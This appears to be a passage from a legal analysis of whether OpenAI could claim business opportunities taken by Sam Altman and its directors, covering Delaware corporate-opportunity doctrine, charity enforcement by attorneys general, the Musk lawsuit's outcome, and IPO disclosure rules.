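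OpenAI would have had a weak claim to Stoke. The main sign that OpenAI wanted a rocket company is that Altman proposed buying one, and by February 2026 he was calling space-based data centers "ridiculous." The Journal's report did not list rockets among OpenAI's core businesses, and the company had recently told employees to cut back on side projects. The talks are no longer active. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) mentions, second-hand, employees and board members who were unaware of the Stoke and Helion proposals or uncomfortable with them. The difference matters because, if the directors never heard about Stoke, OpenAI never had a chance to decide whether it wanted the company.

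That leaves the shares Hydrazine already owned. The date of that purchase is not public, but a small investment in a rocket startup would hardly have been OpenAI's opportunity unless OpenAI was already interested in space.

Merge Labs raises even less of a problem. Altman helped establish this brain-computer interface startup as a rival to Musk's Neuralink, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company. Business Today reports that Altman sits on Merge's board but holds no equity, so he has no shares for OpenAI to claim. Brain implants were also far from anything OpenAI did, and OpenAI did get a stake, though one could still ask why it had to buy into a company that its own chief executive helped to start.

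### How wide is OpenAI's line of business?

OpenAI needs chips, electricity, data centers and ways to reach its users. If needing something were enough for a claim, OpenAI could claim an interest in companies across many industries, including many of the hundreds of startups in Altman's portfolio.

OpenAI's business can reasonably be read broadly. Layton's definition covers whatever a company could naturally grow into, and OpenAI's chip plans show how quickly a company can move into a supplier's business. Altman's lack of direct equity in OpenAI is another reason for a broad reading, because he gains little when an opportunity goes to the company and perhaps a great deal when he keeps it. Layton wanted a strict rule to remove that kind of temptation.

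The case for a narrow reading is that a company that needs a product has an interest in buying it, but usually not in owning the manufacturer. Every company uses electricity, for example, but a supermarket's directors aren't expected to offer it every power station they come across. Loft was an exception because Guth had left it dependent on a supplier that he controlled. A very broad rule would also make it hard to recruit directors who know the AI industry, and Chief Justice Veasey worried in Broz's case about rules that leave directors unable to do outside business.

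The narrow reading seems better for most of Altman's investments, until OpenAI starts looking into owning that kind of business itself. This fits the rule against judging with hindsight, because it judges each investment by OpenAI's plans at the time. OpenAI had started looking into a chip business of its own by October 2023, but not by 2018, when Altman invested in Rain. There is also no sign that OpenAI wanted to own a power company in 2021, when he made his large investment in Helion.

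Its weakness is that a chief executive has a lot of influence over what the company looks into, and could prevent it from developing an interest by never raising the subject. A judge could deal with this by considering what informed directors would have wanted, which is roughly how Veasey used the testimony of Broz's colleagues.

OpenAI's charitable mission makes it harder to say which opportunities it could have claimed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that the charity's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity." AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most human work. Because the mission is to secure that benefit rather than to build AGI, the charity's interests could extend to chip supply, energy and even a rival lab, which all affect how AGI turns out.

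But it could also narrow them, since a business would not belong to the charity merely because it was profitable or helped OpenAI build AGI sooner. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to assist that project. The mission could therefore require OpenAI to leave its main business to somebody else. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of its holding companies, also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

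The mission probably narrows OpenAI's claims less than this suggests. A charity can spend profits on its purposes, and the Aestas agreement let the company reinvest all its cash flow in research, so an insider who diverts a profitable business still costs the charity money. The charity's founding document also rules out advancing "the private gain of any person," which does not help insiders defend taking such a business for themselves.

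The mission matters less for ventures that began after October 2025, when OpenAI Group took over the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but can weigh other interests in other decisions. A chip or device venture would therefore look much like an opportunity for any other company. The restructuring left the charity with 26 percent of OpenAI Group's common equity, so if an opportunity belonged to the charity, passing it to OpenAI Group would give the charity only about a quarter of the value. At the time, all but one of the charity's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so almost the same people would have decided which of the two had the better claim.

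### Directors with AI businesses of their own

Some of OpenAI's directors have run or backed companies much closer to its business than a rocket maker is. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 while on OpenAI's board. Inflection later released its own chatbot. Hoffman left the board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid possible conflicts.

Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app offers chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Bret Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, before he became OpenAI's chair. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* listed both as board members in October 2025.

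Broz was not disloyal for openly owning a competitor, and a known outside business doesn't make these directors disloyal either. But he won partly because a broker brought him the license independently and CIS didn't want it. Taylor's position is similar in one respect, since Sierra already existed when he joined OpenAI's board. If Sierra won a customer that had approached it directly, he would have a good defense. If he learned in OpenAI's boardroom that a large customer wanted service agents and Sierra then took the contract, his position would be much closer to Guth's. Recusing himself from OpenAI's decision would not entitle Sierra to that contract. Nothing public suggests that Sierra has won a contract this way.

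Hoffman's case is harder to compare because Inflection was a whole company, not a single license. OpenAI could not own the general idea of starting an AI lab, just as Outlaw Beverage could not own the idea of a private-label drink. A claim would need a more specific opportunity, such as an investor or a team that OpenAI was already pursuing. If Hoffman had already taken such an opportunity, his resignation could not have excused it, though it did reduce later conflicts.

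Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) challenged shared directors under section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law that restricts one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The law can apply even if the person never takes business from either corporation, so a violation reveals little about the person's loyalty. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that OpenAI counts some directors as independent even though they have ties to the company through other businesses. Those ties matter if those directors vote on whether OpenAI wants an opportunity.

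### Could OpenAI have waived its claims?

Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporation law has let a company give up its interest in specified business opportunities, or classes of them, before anyone takes one. The company can do this in its certificate of incorporation or by a vote of its board. Frankenreiter and Talley (2026), who built a collection of corporate charters to study waivers, cover this provision alongside section 102(b)(7), an older one that lets a charter shield directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. An opportunity waiver goes further because taking an opportunity is not disloyal once the company has given up its claim to it.

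Such waivers are useful to venture capitalists, who often sit on several boards in one industry. Without a waiver, two or three companies might claim the same deal. But a waiver can also let managers keep opportunities the company would have wanted, and a company might invest less in research if its executives could turn the results into businesses of their own. In a study of these waivers, Rauterberg and Talley (2017) point to a large body of research that links credible control of conflicts to higher company value. That research is a reason for caution, though a narrow waiver could still be worthwhile if it brings in a good director.

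A waiver from OpenAI could have settled much of the uncertainty about Altman's ventures. For example, the board could have renounced any claim to fusion companies and kept its claim to chip makers. But section 144 would still have applied to OpenAI's later purchases from the fusion companies, and the waiver would not have let Altman use OpenAI's staff and money to build them.

It is unclear whether any OpenAI company has adopted a waiver. Not For Private Gain's statement describes several provisions of OpenAI Group's certificate and mentions no waiver, but it was about control of the company, not outside investments. The published excerpt of the Aestas agreement contains no waiver either, but it mostly covers the transfer and vesting of members' interests, and a waiver would normally appear elsewhere. A board can also adopt a waiver by resolution without publishing it. OpenAI's planned public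 offering may eventually help, because a company must attach its certificate to the public version of its registration papers. The papers OpenAI filed in June 2026 were confidential, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

A waiver by the nonprofit would be the hardest to defend. Its directors would have to explain how letting its chief executive take a valuable opportunity served humanity rather than his private gain. They might argue that he would not have taken the job otherwise, and that he was worth more to the mission than the investments he kept.

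## Who could enforce these duties at OpenAI?

Apart from OpenAI's own directors, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are best placed to enforce these duties. Both supervise the OpenAI nonprofit, but neither is known to have challenged a deal involving Altman's outside investments. Since October 2025, OpenAI Group has also had shareholders, who could sue over some of the newer deals.

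### A charity with no shareholders

Delaware holds charity directors to largely the same duties as business directors. An article in LegalTech News quotes *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court measured nonprofit directors' duties by the standards courts had developed for business corporations. The rules on corporate opportunities and interested transactions should therefore bind the OpenAI nonprofit's leaders too.

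Enforcing those rules is harder. In both leading cases the company itself sued, but only after the defendant had lost his influence over it. Guth had resigned from Loft, and PriCellular had replaced the CIS directors who supported Broz. If a company's board won't sue, a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. A charity has no shareholders to bring such a suit, and nobody can take it over by buying stock.

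OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry includes its certificate of incorporation and its early bylaws, which took effect in January 2016. Under the certificate, the nonprofit has no stock and no members, but the bylaws make the directors its members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Under either document, nobody outside the board can vote a director out.

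Article VII of the bylaws covers interested transactions, which are contracts the nonprofit makes with its directors or officers, with businesses in which they have a financial interest, or with organizations they also help run. It protects these contracts if informed, disinterested directors approve them or if they are fair, which are much the same conditions as in the old section 144. It applies only to contracts with the nonprofit itself, so it probably wouldn't cover a deal signed by one of the nonprofit's LLCs.

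Article VII also requires directors and officers to obey any conflict-of-interest policies the nonprofit has. A critic could argue that an executive who broke the policy also broke the bylaws, and the section 144 safe harbors do not protect a deal that violated the bylaws. But OpenAI has not published the policy, and it may have changed the bylaws since 2016.

Because OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, suing falls mainly to public officials. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets in his state.

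California lets a few other people sue as well. Until 1964 only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Musk's case. The California Supreme Court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because the attorney general could not realistically police every charity. It still did not let the general public sue, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue because he had donated to OpenAI.

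By the same reasoning, an OpenAI director could probably sue over a colleague's misconduct. A donor's right to sue is narrower because it depends on the purpose of the gift. To challenge the Helion agreements, for instance, a donor would have to show that the agreements diverted charitable assets from that purpose. The nonprofit's certificate would help, because it bars any of the charity's income or assets from benefiting a director or officer.

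### What the board knew about Altman's interests

The board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. It said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it did not mention his investments. Later reports described a complaint that directors knew too little about those investments.

Altman returned within days of his dismissal. More than 90 percent of employees had demanded that he come back and threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a sale of their shares. Adam D'Angelo was the only director from the old board to keep his seat. The lawyers writing in LegalTech News distinguished legal control from actual power. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman but could not run the company without the people who wanted him back.

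That experience could discourage a future board from confronting him, although the old board also handled the dismissal badly, giving little explanation and seeming unprepared for the reaction. A board that objected to a particular deal and had documents to support its objection might fare better. It could also refuse the deal without dismissing anyone.

The new board commissioned an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but it released only a summary of the review. OpenAI's new audit committee was to review the conflicts of interest of directors and officers, including Altman.

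OpenAI's 2016 bylaws already required an audit committee in any year when the nonprofit had to report to California and had revenue of at least $2 million. OpenAI probably passed that revenue threshold early, since Musk alone was giving $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. The committee's job was to oversee the accounts and the outside auditor, not to review executives' investments. But the bylaws barred staff from sitting on it, as well as anyone with a material financial interest in an entity doing business with the nonprofit.

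Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, defended Altman at the Musk trial. He called Altman "transparent" and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Taylor joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so he can speak from experience about the Helion agreements of 2024 and 2026, but not about the Rain letter in 2019 or Altman's recommendation of Helion to the board in late 2022. The directors who complained had served during that earlier period, and Altman may have told the new board more than he told the old one.

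### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

OpenAI's restructuring gave the attorneys general some leverage, because either could have objected to it. Jennings reviewed the plan for over a year, advised by independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. She and Bonta let it go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI made a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is binding, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it.

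The memorandum confirms that the nonprofit's directors owe it duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law. Several other terms are relevant to conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared each commitment with what OpenAI had made public.

| Commitment | What OpenAI decides for itself | What was public by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Which outside ties would compromise a director | Altman is the only manager on the board, but OpenAI has not said which directors it counts as independent |
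| "Robust" conflict-of-interest policies | What the policies contain and whether to publish them | No details |
| Audit, compensation and nominating committees made up of independent directors | Who sits on them | No confirmation that they exist |
| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, by late October 2026 | Whom to choose | No one named |
| Yearly training on fiduciary duties for directors who sit on both boards | What to teach, through OpenAI Group's compliance chief and outside lawyers | No confirmation that it has taken place |

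The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish most of this information, so its absence does not mean that OpenAI broke these promises. The deadline for the second director has passed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

Vélez and Vince also run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. The old bylaws would probably have kept them off the nonprofit's audit committee if their interests in those companies were material. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's board can decide that such ties don't matter and put both men on its own audit committee. A looser standard is partly justified, because so many large companies buy from OpenAI that a strict one would exclude many experienced candidates. Running an OpenAI customer also gives neither man a stake in Helion, so either could still count as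 disinterested in a Helion deal under section 144. The greater risk is that a director who values the relationship with OpenAI will hesitate to oppose its chief executive.

The attorneys general also have no right to advance notice of interested transactions. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change in OpenAI Group's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A power contract with a company that Altman partly owns requires neither this notice nor the nonprofit's approval. Bonta's office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the changes that require notice.

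His office could still raise the matter at its regular meetings with OpenAI, which senior people from OpenAI Group must attend every quarter if asked. He also reserved all his legal rights in the memorandum, so he could investigate a deal it doesn't mention. The limits are mostly practical, because unless OpenAI volunteers the information, his staff may first learn of a conflicted deal from press reports.

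Zico Kolter probably has the most independent view of anyone inside OpenAI. In September he was still the only director to serve solely on the nonprofit's board. He chairs its safety committee and may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and committees. He testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release and had met no resistance. The nonprofit can therefore restrain the business when it has clear authority. But Kolter's committee has no such authority over conflicts of interest, and he can observe the audit committee but not vote on it. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to oversee OpenAI Group.

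### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit brought many of Altman's holdings to light, but the suit was not about them. Musk alleged that OpenAI's leaders had taken the roughly $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business. At trial he accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted as much as $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also sought Altman's removal from the board.

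The outcome depended on when the harm occurred. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off date for the first claim as August 5, 2021, exactly three years before Musk sued. The other two claims had cut-offs in November 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI argued that Musk was too late because it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits.

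There was evidence for both sides. Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or had told him that substantially all of the nonprofit's assets had moved to the new company. She left the dispute to a jury.

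On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality." OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision and said that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts," according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Savitt overstated what the jury found, because the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk is right that the merits remain open, but a time limit is more than a technicality because it protects defendants from having to answer for old events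 after memories have faded.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. He had not yet filed the appeal then, and there has been no public sign of a ruling since. He would have a hard time winning because, as Gonzalez Rogers pointed out, the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. Even if he won at a new trial, that would not establish that any of Altman's outside investments was disloyal.

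The lawsuit produced evidence that could help somebody else bring such a claim. In March 2018, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new commercial venture that would sell "vertically integrated AI training hardware" and related services. He invested in Rain that same year, about five years before the press reported OpenAI's interest in making chips. If OpenAI was meant to own the venture, its claim to the Rain investment is somewhat stronger than its public plans suggest, though still weak.

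Time limits could also bar claims based on this evidence. If a court applied a three-year limit to the 2024 Helion agreement, it would expire in 2027, unless the facts had been hidden. A private claim over the 2019 Rain letter is probably already too late.

### Congress and the SEC

The House Oversight Committee can investigate OpenAI but cannot make Altman repay anything. Its chairman, James Comer, asked by letter for a briefing from an OpenAI legal officer and for documents going back to 2015 about the audit committee and the company's conflict policies, all by May 22, 2026. The letter does not demand Altman's testimony, although some press accounts reported that Comer had demanded it. It is not public whether OpenAI handed over the documents. They could show what the policies required when OpenAI signed each deal, but Comer's stated aim is to inform possible legislation.

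Six Republican attorneys general, from Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana, took their concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They worried that self-dealing could hurt state pension funds and ordinary investors after OpenAI sells shares to the public. At a valuation of around $850 billion, OpenAI would soon join the major stock indexes, and many funds would then have to buy its shares. The SEC has not responded publicly. It would mainly look at whether OpenAI tells investors the truth, because the duty of loyalty is a matter of state law. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that duty for the charity, but neither is among the six.

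A public offering would force OpenAI to disclose more than any of these inquiries has so far, including at least part of what it has kept private since 2023. Under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company must disclose transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer or a close relative of either has a material interest. It must also describe its policy for approving such transactions and identify any that were not reviewed or did not follow the policy. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the confidential filing of June 2026 to lead to closer scrutiny of Altman's investments.

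The rule has gaps, however. A registration statement covers roughly the last three financial years, so one filed in 2027 would go back to the start of 2024 and include both Helion agreements but not the Rain letter. A stake of less than 10 percent in the other company generally does not count as a material interest if it is the executive's only connection to the deal, so OpenAI could probably leave out Cerebras.

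Investors will also have to wait, because OpenAI has moved its initial public offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). After the offering, buyers could sue if the registration statement misled them about a material fact, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to describe Altman's interests accurately.

Public shareholders would have limited power over the deals. Shareholders of OpenAI Group can bring derivative suits, but Delaware generally requires them to have owned shares when the disputed deal took place. Someone who first buys shares in 2027 could not challenge the Helion agreement of March 2026, but an employee or investor who already held shares that month could try. The nonprofit, which is a large shareholder, could also sue if its directors were willing, but nearly all of them also sit on OpenAI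 Group's board. Public shareholders could not replace OpenAI Group's directors, because only the nonprofit can appoint them.
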